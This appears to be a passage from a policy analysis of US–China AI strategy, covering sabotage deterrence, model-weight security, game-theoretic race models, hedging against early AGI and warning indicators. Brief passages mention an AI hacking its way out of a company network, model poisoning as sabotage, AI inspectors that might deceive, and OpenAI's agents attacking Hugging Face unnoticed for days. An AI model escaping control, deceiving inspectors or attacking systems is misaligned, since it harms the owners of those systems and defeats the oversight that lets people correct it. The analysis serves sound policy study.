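Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it did, there is about a 60 percent chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay the American program by at least six months, and then about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore roughly 25 percent. These are one researcher's estimates,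 but they show how a threat can probably fail even when each step is plausible.

Critics doubt both the threat of attack and the information behind it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, so each side might watch the other with growing suspicion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that a country could miss a breakthrough that lets its rival dominate, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and carry out needless sabotage. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, has also questioned with Delaney whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart.

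In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the pursuit of superintelligence creates these tensions with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence does not require a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure must be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They propose that fully automated AI research be one activity that provokes sabotage, and that small early attacks be used to warn a rival before larger ones.

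This is a reasonable defense of limited sabotage, but it does not solve the problem of relying on missile strikes as a last resort. Cyberattacks may stop working as AI projects improve their security, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that only missile strikes would then remain, which would be extremely unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability would require each side to be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it. A country that secures its AI program makes both harder for its rivals.

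Sabotage could also create the danger it is meant to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "model poisoning", in which an attacker secretly corrupts a model, as a possible method. If the developer did not notice, it might release a system whose behavior neither country could predict. A planner worried about misalignment should therefore prefer sabotage that stops a training run over sabotage that changes what the model learns.

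### Protecting model weights

Protecting a model's weights is the hardest case because there are good reasons both to support it and to worry about it in either future. It keeps a rival state or a criminal from copying the model, and it may also keep the model from copying itself. Brundage describes how an AI might hack its way out of a company's network to pursue its goal without interference. Limits on how much data can leave the building would help against both human thieves and an escaping model.

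Brundage suggests that the United States and China may each benefit if the other has good security. Each might like to be able to break into the other's nuclear command system, but on the whole prefers that the other's weapons be safe from terrorists and mistakes. Similarly, if an American company develops a model that can design biological weapons, China has little reason to want a terrorist group to steal it. AI companies were far from having good security in 2025. Brundage cites a finding by RAND researchers that the companies were years away from being able to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

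The case against strong security depends on what a planner expects from sabotage. Delaney explains that people who want MAIM to succeed might advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, because it would let rivals see less of an AI project and leave them fewer options short of a missile strike. People who prefer an American race might instead advise protecting data centers as strongly as possible. The two groups disagree about security because they disagree about whether the United States should be able to build superintelligence alone.

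Their disagreement is narrower than it appears, because preventing theft and preventing sabotage are different goals. A company could make it almost impossible for criminals to copy a model's weights, yet a rival could disrupt the project by cutting a visible power line to the data center. Many defenses still serve both goals. An attacker who cannot enter the network can neither steal the weights nor interrupt the training run.

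Secrecy is a separate harm. A company, like a secret national project, might cite security to restrict knowledge of a model's abilities and accidents to a few executives and officials. Fewer people could then catch a misaligned model, and an obedient one would give those few people power that nobody else can check. Weight security should therefore pass the break-even test easily when it only restricts copying. When it also restricts oversight, a planner should count that restriction as part of h, and weight security may no longer pass.

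### Can a shared danger make cooperation rational?

If a misaligned AI would harm every country, governments might have a selfish reason to slow down together. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simple RAND model to work out when this would be true. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, the other receives B, and both pay a cost c if either of them accelerated. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a probability x of finishing first, where x is less than one half. A country gains by being the only one to accelerate when:

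(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12. The table shows the two countries' average payoffs when the shared cost is below 12 and when it is above 12.

| Choices | Shared cost of 5 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 70 and 70 | 70 and 70 |
| Only the first accelerates | 77 and 53 | 62 and 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 and 65 | 50 and 50 |

With a loss of 5, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, so both end up with 65 instead of the 70 they would get if both were careful. With a loss of 20, neither wants to accelerate if the other is careful, so mutual caution is stable. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slows down alone gets 38 instead of 50. Fear of a catastrophe makes cooperation possible but not certain, and each government still needs a way to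 verify what the other is doing.

Both governments also have to share the fear of misalignment. If American officials believe the cost is 20 but know that Chinese officials believe it is 5, they should expect China to accelerate, and their best response is to accelerate too. Evidence about misalignment is therefore more useful if both governments see it and trust it. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the two countries have identical beliefs in their model.

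The result also depends on the model's assumption that a second country's acceleration adds no danger. If it added more than 12 points to the shared cost in the example, a country would do better to stay careful even when its rival raced. That seems possible, since a second reckless project could also cause an accident.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a more pessimistic version of the same game. Cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root then adds three features that each make competition worse: a powerful new weapon that AGI makes possible, repeated decisions, and the option of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment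 and the spread of AGI to other groups.

In both models, a large enough shared danger can change the incentives, but the models differ on the effect of repetition. Abraham and colleagues find that repeated decisions can support cooperation if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and each side can detect and punish cheating. Root finds that repetition increases instability. The result seems to depend on what the players can do to each other between rounds, so neither model is good evidence that time alone will lead the two governments to cooperate. The models are more useful for identifying what diplomats would have to change: the expected value of winning, the perceived danger, and the ability to verify.

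### Mazarr's proposal of restraint and resilience

Mazarr thinks governments can avoid much of this conflict because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Neither country would then face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. Serious harm would come more often from terrorists using AI or from systems that escape control. Mazarr calls the resulting strategy Resilient Equilibrium.

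The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and about accidents, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society harder to disrupt. It would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that no attacker could expect to destroy it and escape retaliation. This part resembles the strategy of Frelinger and Mueller, which is meant neither to win the race nor to restrict it.

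Most of these measures are useful whether the threat comes from a rival or from misaligned AI. Better intelligence can reveal a Chinese breakthrough or a runaway model. A country gives up little by promising not to attack if the attack would not have worked anyway. Mazarr's plan also includes broad work on alignment and control, which the usual comparison of racing with deterrence can leave out.

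Two parts still help against a rival but do harm if AI is misaligned. Investing to keep up is prudent against a rival, but if each country defines keeping up as being slightly ahead, they are racing. If companies disperse and hide their data centers, an enemy has trouble destroying them, but so does a government that needs to shut down a rogue AI running there. A reliable way to disconnect each site would reduce the second problem, but would carry the same security risk as the switches that RAND's players discussed for robots.

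The plan is weakest if Mazarr is wrong that AI progress will be gradual. If automated AI research produced superintelligence within a few months, promises of restraint might collapse when they mattered most. Mazarr believes resilience would absorb some of the shock. It might do so against a human attacker, but it would help much less against a system that was improving faster than the defenses.

### When restraint is the costly choice

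Restraint has the opposite pattern. A pause in AI development could prevent a catastrophe if nobody knows how to control the next system, but under rivalry it could give a hostile state a lasting lead. If a pause brings a benefit g under misalignment and a loss l under rivalry, it is worthwhile on average only when p, the probability of misalignment, is above l / (g + l).

Verification has a large effect on both the loss and the gain from a pause. Suppose the United States would lose 6 points by pausing alone if its rival's AI is obedient, but gain only 1 if the AI is misaligned, because the rival may build the dangerous system anyway. The pause then makes sense only if the probability of misalignment is above 86 percent. If both countries pause and can check each other, the American loss might be 1 and the gain 8, so a probability above 11 percent would be enough. People who reject a unilateral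 pause and people who support a verified joint one may therefore agree about how likely misalignment is.

Arms control has failed in this way before. Brundage notes that the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it on a large scale. AI would be harder to verify in some respects because code is easy to hide, and Kreps warns that a country that discloses its work may suffer if its rival does not. But training the most capable models requires large numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so a secret AGI project might be easier for inspectors to detect than a small biological laboratory.

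The risk of restraint also depends on whether nuclear weapons would still deter a rival with more advanced AI. If Fearon is right that they would, a country that falls behind in AI could lose markets and influence but still prevent an invasion. If he is wrong, its survival could be at stake. It is inconsistent to assume that an AI lead would be decisive when arguing for a race, but treat a rival's lead as harmless when arguing for a pause.

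### Designs that reduce the conflict

Planners can often redesign a measure so that it does less harm if AI is misaligned. If a change reduces that harm, h, from 9 to 3 and the benefit against rivals, b, from 3 to 2, the break-even probability of misalignment rises from 25 to 40 percent. More officials could then support the measure without first settling their disagreement about misalignment.

For model weights, the obvious change is to combine strict security with independent inspection. A company would keep the weights in a heavily protected facility, where cleared outside inspectors would test the model. The inspectors could also examine training records and report dangerous behavior to an agency that does not depend on the project's success. They would not need to remove the weights or publish the design. The weights would be difficult to steal, and the company's executives would not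 be the only judges of the model's safety.

The same approach could make a national project less dangerous. The project's inspectors should not work for the official responsible for beating China, and its rules could require a pause if the inspectors found evidence of deception. Military commanders could adopt AI quickly for translation or maintenance but require slower tests for any AI that selects targets or controls other systems. Each restriction would sacrifice some speed but keep much of the benefit against rivals.

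Inspection between rival states is harder because inspectors can also be spies. Brundage describes two possible methods. Special hardware might confirm that a developer followed certain rules without revealing the rest of its work, and countries could account for how they used most of their computing power, so that little is left for a secret project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI to carry out inspections that protect confidential information. That could reduce spying, but each country would have to trust the inspecting AI, which is difficult if they are inspecting because AI may deceive people.

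In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to reduce how much inspectors need to see. Members would make military systems recognizable, for instance by using distinct hardware, so inspectors could spend less time in civilian companies. This would help more with military rivalry than with misalignment, since a civilian system can also escape control.

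Delaney considers research on verification worthwhile whether someone favors MAIM or an American race, because it keeps an agreement possible. If a government later decides to race, it will have lost only the research budget. But if it decides to pause and has no working inspection methods, others may not believe it has paused. The research needs to start well before that decision, since the nuclear powers took years to develop and negotiate the verification methods in their arms control agreements.

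## Hedging against the early arrival of AGI

Research on verification is a hedge because a government pays for it now and benefits mainly if it later decides to pause. Officials face a similar choice about whether to prepare for early AGI, which might arrive before their country has the agencies, laws and equipment to cope with it. Much of the money spent on preparation will be wasted if AGI takes decades. The decision depends on how much the preparation costs, how likely AGI is to come early, how much harm the preparation would prevent and how long it would take to put in place.

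### What a hedge buys

A no-regret action never leaves a government worse off than doing nothing, so officials can adopt it without a view on when AGI will arrive. A hedge usually does leave the government worse off, except in the future it guards against. Fire insurance works the same way. Most homeowners who buy it get nothing back, but that doesn't make it a mistake. To decide whether a hedge is worth its price, officials need at least a rough probability. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, L is the loss that the hedge would prevent and c is its cost, then:

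Average gain = (p × L) − c, which is positive when p > c / L

Suppose that an unprepared country would lose 40 points if AGI arrived early, and that it could halve the loss by giving up 1 point to prepare. Preparing would save 20 points if AGI arrived early, so it is worthwhile if the chance of early AGI is above 1/20, or 5 percent. At a 10 percent chance, preparing gains 1 point on average.

Using the wrong values for L and p in this formula can easily make a hedge look better than it is. L is only the part of the loss that the preparation prevents. A plan that sacrifices 1 point to save 1 of the 40 can never produce a net gain, however bad the remaining loss is. p is the chance that AGI arrives early and causes the loss. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving early but would do the damage in only one of ten such cases, p is 3 percent, and the preparation in the example is not worthwhile.

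Officials who disagree about timelines can still agree on a hedge that requires only a small sacrifice. An official who puts the chance of a damaging early arrival at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent should both give up 1 point to prevent a loss of 20. If the hedge required 8 points, the break-even probability would be 40 percent, and only the second official should accept it.

### Staged investment

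A government can also pay for designs and legal authority now and build only if it sees AGI coming. Suppose the designs and authority cost 0.2 points, building still costs 1, and the chance of early AGI is 10 percent.

| Approach | Average cost | Average loss prevented | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Design now, build on a warning that never fails | 0.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Design now, build on a warning that misses half the time | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

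Staging saves money because the government rarely has to build anything. But it is better than building now only if the warning detects at least 63 percent of early arrivals, and the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were evenly divided on whether there would be reliable warning signs. False alarms do much less damage than missed warnings. If a warning detected every early arrival but also gave a false alarm in half of the other futures, staging would still gain 1.25 points on average.

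The best approach also depends on how likely early AGI is. If the warning would fail to come half the time, staging is the better choice when the probability of early AGI is between about 2 and 8 percent. Above that, the government should build now, because waiting for a warning it may never get puts too much at risk.

RAND has proposed a national strategy based on a similar idea, called Freedom of Action (summarized in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). The United States would spend money now to keep its options open, because the best strategy depends on five unanswered questions: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can suppress another country's program. For example, cooperation becomes possible if restraint is feasible, while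 acting alone may make sense if the United States can gain and keep a decisive lead. Some spending would be useful in either case, such as spending to learn more about who has large amounts of computing power.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, stresses that this would be expensive. He compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Some options also exclude each other, which is a harder problem because a country must at some point give up one to keep the other. For example, a country that keeps developing AI as fast as possible, in case a decisive lead is feasible, may build the dangerous systems that a moratorium was meant to prevent.

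### Hedges that take too long

A hedge that takes three years to build is useless if AGI arrives in two. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of AGI within five years, spread evenly at 2 percent a year. A preparation that takes three years helps only in the last two, when the combined chance of AGI is 4 percent. That is below the 5 percent break-even point, so the preparation is not worth buying. One that takes a year helps in the last four years, when the chance is 8 percent, and is worth buying.

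Shorter timelines make preparations more urgent but less likely to be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that under the shortest credible forecasts, many of the preparations they recommend may not be finished before AGI arrives. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and give priority to whatever they can finish quickly. A three-year project started now would still finish too late if AGI were certain to arrive in two years, but when the date is uncertain, starting now improves the chance of finishing in time.

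Preparing designs and legal authority in advance can save money and reduce how much warning a government needs. If this preparation takes two of a project's three years, a government that has already done it needs only one year of warning.

Military equipment has much longer lead times. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have been deployed. Since submarines deter an attack partly because they are hard to find, this could weaken American nuclear deterrence. The tenfold increase is an assumption, and progress in finding submarines may depend on slow tests at sea as much as on new ideas. But a navy could hedge cheaply by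 studying other ways to protect its missiles, without canceling the submarines.

### The asymmetry of costs

A common argument for planning around short timelines is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments may regulate chaotically in response. If it arrives in 2050, the only apparent downside for a government that began preparing in the 2020s is that it trained experts and built testing facilities early, and it could use both in the meantime.

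However, money spent on a speculative future is not available for present problems. Rules that come too early can favor large companies, which can afford to comply, and can hinder open-source developers and people who use today's AI for defense. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted because of a bad rule, so officials tend to give these losses too little weight compared with a disaster they can easily picture.

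The two sides are partly talking about different preparations. The argument for short timelines is about experts and testing facilities, which keep much of their value if AGI arrives late, while the argument against is mostly about regulation, which may not. The asymmetry is therefore fairly convincing for experts and testing facilities, but much less so for regulation.

Even a testing facility needs continued spending after it opens. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. If a facility opened in 2027 and AGI did not arrive until 2050, it might have to replace its main tests about 11 times. If upkeep costs 0.2 points a year and the facility would prevent a loss of 20 points, its value as a hedge justifies the upkeep only while the chance of that loss is above 1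 percent a year. Below that, the facility is worth keeping only if its other uses make up the difference.

Sarma and colleagues respond to the disagreement by recommending actions that do reasonably well across several futures. This is good advice where such actions exist, but it does not cover how much a government should spend on a hedge that helps only if AGI comes early.

### Which policies depend on timelines

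Sarma and colleagues also sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives and by what should prompt a government to act.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing of AI models, tracking of progress, international forums | Now, whatever the timeline |
| Security and safety measures | When AI shows a dangerous ability, and on the assumption that this could happen soon |
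| Support for research, computing infrastructure and talent | Continuously, whatever the timeline |
| Help for displaced workers | When economic effects appear, using programs set up beforehand |

The policy for workers is a staged hedge. A government can wait to pay larger unemployment benefits until people start losing jobs, but it needs years beforehand to pass the laws, find the money and set up the programs. Sarma and colleagues warn that even this hedge may fail if AI automates a wide range of office work quickly, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

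They give a similar reason for assuming short timelines in security policy, since building a testing facility too early would do far less harm than letting a dangerous ability catch a government by surprise. They don't apply this reasoning to strict safety requirements for companies, which they consider sensible only if timelines are short. International forums are also a less obvious choice than their place in the table suggests. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners to rate ways of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, international coordination came last. A forum may still be worth having because it costs little, even if some of those who would pay for it don't expect much from it.

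### Should innovation spending ignore timelines?

Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should support innovation continuously, whenever they expect AGI to arrive. Research programs and training take years to produce results, so a government that stops and restarts them with every new forecast loses much of their value and may fall behind competitors with steadier policies.

The value of investments that take years to produce results depends on when AGI arrives. A doctoral program that admits students in 2027 will produce few researchers before 2031. If AGI arrived in 2029 and could do their work, the government would have gained more from a one-year project to test the new systems. If AGI arrives in 2045, the students are probably a better investment than a large stock of computer chips bought in 2027, which will be obsolete long before then. So a government should divide its spending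 according to when it expects AGI, even if the total stays the same.

Innovation spending can also bring AGI closer, which leaves less time for safety research. Sarma and colleagues recognize this elsewhere, when they ask forecasters to estimate how timelines would change under different investment policies. They also describe the government's task as keeping the US competitive advantage, which makes rivalry the main concern from the start. A narrower version of their claim seems right: governments should not cut basic research and training each time a forecast changes. But this does not imply that beliefs about timelines should make no difference.

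### What security professionals expect

Many people who work on US national security expect AGI soon enough for these choices to matter now. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 63 percent of respondents gave 2032 or earlier as their best guess for AGI's arrival, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier. The survey defined AGI demandingly, as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median estimate for the transition to superintelligence was 2038.

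These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A respondent whose best guess is 2032 thinks AGI is about as likely to arrive by then as later. Someone whose best guess is 2040 may still see a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030, and could reasonably support a hedge that is worthwhile if that chance is above 5 percent.

The respondents expected AGI soon, but most thought it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About a quarter (26 percent) saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, commonly between one and five percent, and a majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below one percent. A hedge whose only benefit was to prevent such a catastrophe would therefore have to be cheap to persuade most of them.

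Respondents disagreed widely about how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent set the limit below one percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name one. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers about both the risk and their limit, 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. An official who holds that view might reasonably spend more on a hedge than its average gain would justify, because the average doesn't account for the official's aversion to disaster.

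The Institute for Security and Technology invited 350 people to take the survey, and the 111 who answered may have been unusually interested in AGI. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked real systems, so the same people might give more worried answers today. The senior security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed were less willing to commit themselves than the survey respondents. None was confident that they could predict how AI would affect international security or that they knew the best course of action.

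Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum also favored early planning because expert forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved earlier over time. This trend is a weaker reason than it seems, because a forecaster who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now, so current forecasts should already reflect the trend. But Todd's comparison of recent predictions with events suggests that many forecasters adjust too slowly.

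### AGI Rideout as a hedge against a rival's lead

A government may also want to hedge against another country reaching AGI first. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is partly such a hedge. They see serious danger in the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because this belief drives an all-out race.

The United States would invest in making its AI industry more resilient and in developing ways to counter military uses of AI that a rival might introduce quickly. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, lists specific measures: hardened and dispersed facilities, spare capacity and protection for key staff. It also describes two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The center would monitor rivals' programs and look for dangerous military applications.

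Frelinger and Mueller do not propose trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, they also reject preventive attacks on a rival's AI infrastructure, which the supporters of mutual sabotage would allow.

The model for these hedges is the developments that made the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War more stable. Early in that rivalry, a surprise attack might have destroyed many of a country's bombers on the ground, and a government that fears such an attack has a reason to strike first. Submarines and hardened missile silos reduced this fear, because enough weapons would survive for a country to ride out an attack and retaliate. If American AI development could survive sabotage, and American defenses could adapt to new weapons, a president who heard a rumor of a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to panic. China would also gain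 less by attacking.

The strategy could therefore reduce the damage if a rival took the lead and make a war over a suspected lead less likely. It also depends on fewer assumptions than a race does. *Analytical Evaluation Report* lists five that supporters of a race need: the United States gets AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack to prevent it, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, all five would be true only 33 percent of the time. Some are probably positively correlated, so the figure could be higher, but a plan that needs all five is still fragile.

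Rideout also assumes that the country in second place still has something to save. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the second country loses everything whatever it does, waiting has no value as a hedge. Even a small chance of controlling AGI is then better than none, so each country races. In the formula for a hedge, L would be zero, so the hedge would not be worth buying at any price. *Analytical Evaluation Report* makes the related point that the Cold War comparison involves nuclear missiles, which do not improve themselves as AGI might. A country that survived its rival's first advantage could then fall further behind every month.

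How serious this is depends partly on whether nuclear weapons would still protect the lagging country, as Fearon expects. If they did, it would have time to catch up. Otherwise, better-protected data centers would accomplish very little.

The cost of hedging is also uncertain. *Analytical Evaluation Report* disputes the claim that Rideout costs relatively little, arguing that dispersed data centers are less efficient and that hardening them takes engineers away from other work. If a preparation that would prevent a loss of 20 points costs 5 points instead of 1, the break-even probability rises from 5 to 25 percent.

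### When a tiny probability justifies any expense

Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the formula for a hedge to defend almost any amount of precautionary spending if the possible loss is large enough. The RAND strategy paper that Clark summarizes includes an extreme option, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI, where some people could survive if every other approach failed. If a planner counts extinction as a loss of a billion points, a one-in-a-million chance that a settlement would save humanity justifies spending 1,000 points, which is 50 times the loss that the preparation for early AGI was meant to prevent.

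Diminishing returns put some limit on how much a government should spend on hedging. In a simple example, each additional point of spending halves the remaining loss. With a loss of 40 and a probability of 10 percent, the first point prevents an average loss of 2, the second prevents 1 and the third prevents 0.5, which is less than it costs, so the government should stop after the second. If the loss were 1,000 times as large, it should stop after the eleventh. A much greater danger justifies more spending, but nowhere near 1,000 times more, unless each extra point prevents as much loss as the first.

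Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate. For an event without precedent, nobody can reliably distinguish one chance in a million from one in a billion, yet using the second figure instead of the first would cut the justified spending on the settlement from 1,000 points to 1. A preparation might itself have a tiny chance of causing the disaster. For instance, a research program meant to protect a country might help somebody build a dangerous system sooner. If that chance were as large as the chance of preventing the disaster, the preparation would not reduce the overall risk.

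Most of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues named 2032 or earlier as their best guess for when AGI will arrive, so the case for preparing for early AGI does not rest on a tiny probability. Tiny probabilities become a problem when someone justifies a particular expense by the worst thing that early AGI could do.

### Hedges that compete for the same money

A hedge can pass the break-even test and still be a poor choice if another hedge prevents more loss for the same cost. The preparation for early AGI costs 1 point and prevents an average loss of 2. Suppose a disease surveillance system also costs 1 point and has a 40 percent chance of preventing a loss of 10, which is an average of 4. A government with only 1 point to spend should buy the surveillance system. The case for it is even stronger if it would also detect a virus designed with AI.

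Hedges against the same danger also overlap. If two preparations would each halve a loss of 40, the first prevents a loss of 20 and the second prevents only 10 more. Agencies that propose hedges separately are likely to miss this, because each compares its own program with having no protection.

Hedges may also compete for people. A government testing laboratory, an AI response agency and an AI intelligence center would recruit many of the same specialists. If a new intelligence center hires the laboratory's best staff, the country pays for two hedges but is little better protected than it was with one.

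### How a hedge looks to a rival

Another government cannot easily tell whether a country is preparing to survive AGI or to win with it. *Analytical Evaluation Report* suggests that China might see hardened American data centers as preparation for a confrontation or for a technological monopoly. The harm from this misreading could outweigh the benefit of the hedge. For example, if a war would do 40 points of harm, a hedge that makes it 3 percentage points more likely does 1.2 points of expected harm. That would exceed the benefit of a hedge that otherwise gains 1 point on average.

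During the Cold War, hardened missile silos made retaliation more certain, which helped to discourage a first strike. But in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, partly because a country that could protect itself from retaliation might feel free to attack. A protected data center could resemble the silos, because it keeps American AI working after an attack, but it could also resemble missile defenses, because it may let the United States finish a system that China fears.

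Some hedges are more clearly defensive than others. China has little reason to worry about an American hospital that can operate without AI, and somewhat more reason to worry about a secret agency that develops countermeasures to Chinese weapons. The United States could reduce suspicion by explaining publicly what it is protecting and by avoiding, where possible, measures that also speed up its own AI program. Some suspicion would remain, because a country racing to build AGI would offer the same explanation.

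### Preparing for the wrong kind of AGI

Preparations for early AGI may fit today's AI better than the AI that eventually arrives. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power to train them. Pruet and colleagues describe a breakthrough in autumn 2024 that let models do better on hard problems by reasoning longer before answering. A law that identified dangerous models only by the computing power used in training would have missed part of this improvement. Companies and inspectors who had organized their work around the law might also have resisted changing it.

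In the earlier example, AGI has a 90 percent chance of not arriving early. If building now also locked the country into a policy that lost 2 points in those futures, the average gain of 1 point would become a loss of 0.8. Staging reduces this danger because the government makes its most specific choices later, when it knows more about the technology. For much the same reason, Sarma and colleagues favor institutions that can test and track AI systems over bets on a particular technical design.

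Legislators can also limit how long an early choice lasts. They could give an agency the authority to act against dangerous systems, let it revise the technical definition of such systems, and make the law expire after five years unless they renew it. The expiry date would force them to reconsider rules that no longer fit, but AGI could arrive just after the law lapsed.

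## Indicators, warning lists and triggers

A government that waits for signs of AGI before it builds its defenses needs a reliable way to recognize them. Several AGI reports list signs to watch, and RAND researchers have suggested two events that should make planners reconsider their assumptions. By late 2026, one of those events was probably months away, and the other may already have happened, depending on how one counts. Most of the listed signs show how capable AI is, but they show much less about whether people can control it or what rival governments intend.

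### How warning works

Intelligence analysts start with a scenario and work out what an observer would probably see before it happened. If AI were slipping out of human control, for example, developers might find agents doing things nobody had asked for, and might take longer to notice each case. Collecting this evidence requires access to the places where it would appear. Analysts then judge whether the scenario explains the evidence better than the alternatives do. If it does, they warn an official who can act, and the official decides what to do.

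The process can break down at any step. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, gives several examples in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). In the summer of 2001, the US government had a memo about people of interest at Arizona flight schools and separate intelligence that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, but nobody connected the two in time. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals, but managers launched the shuttle anyway. In the summer of 2026, the process failed at an earlier step. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions during their attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not realize for several days that the agents were its own.

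People can also misjudge a warning sign because they remember that it came before a famous disaster and forget the times when no disaster followed. An analyst needs to know how often the sign appears in scenarios where the danger never arrives.

### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in another. Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change an analyst's mind:

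Odds of early AGI after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if AGI is early / chance of the sign if AGI is late)

The fraction in parentheses is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability of early AGI, or odds of 1 to 4. The table shows what the analyst should believe after looking for three signs.

| Chance of the sign if AGI is early | Chance if AGI is late | Likelihood ratio | Probability of early AGI if the sign appears | Probability if it does not |
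|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% | 11% |

The first two signs are equally common when AGI is early, but the second is much more informative because it rarely appears when AGI is late. This difference can change a policy decision. For example, the 8-point hedge against early AGI breaks even at a probability of 40 percent. If early AGI were certain to do the damage, seeing the second sign would reverse the decision about the hedge, but seeing the first would not. The third sign provides very little information because it almost always appears whether AGI is early or late.

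Several weak signs can add up to a strong warning, but only if they are fairly independent. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability from 20 to 50 percent. If the second sign appears whenever the first does, the probability rises only to 33 percent. Investment in AI and forecasts of AGI are likely to be double counted. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, and forecasters in turn treat investment as evidence of progress.

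Analysts have to use judgment to estimate how likely each indicator is under each scenario, because AGI has never arrived and there are no past cases to calculate from. They should write these estimates down before they check the indicators. Otherwise, someone who expects AGI soon and someone who doesn't can both claim afterward that a new result is what they predicted.

### The signs that AGI reports propose

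Sarma and colleagues provide two lists. One contains six signals of when AGI might arrive, each rated for robustness. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the shift of forecasts toward earlier dates rate high. The continuation of scaling laws, by which models improve regularly with more computing power and data, rates medium. Forecasts of a specific date or of AI's economic effects rate low.

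The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive, so a highly rated signal can still be a poor indicator. Investment, for instance, would be enormous if AGI were coming in 2029, but it could also be enormous in a bubble that burst long before AGI arrived. Officials can therefore measure investment well and still learn little about which of these is happening.

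The other list covers what AI can do and how people use it. The first five rows of the table below come from that list, and the last three come from the Federation of American Scientists forum, which also proposed watching how far AI can automate research. The right-hand columns compare how well each indicator distinguishes between the scenarios.

| Sign to watch | Early or late AGI? | Rivalry or misalignment? |
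|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Partly | No |
| Share of AI research that AI does | Yes | No |
| Productivity and adoption | Partly, but perhaps too late | No |
| Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Partly | No |
| Hacking, biological and autonomous abilities | Partly | Hardly |
| Long periods of independent work | Yes | Hardly |
| Useful contributions to military or strategic decisions | Partly | Hardly |
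| Increased bioweapons activity | Hardly | Yes, if people are responsible |

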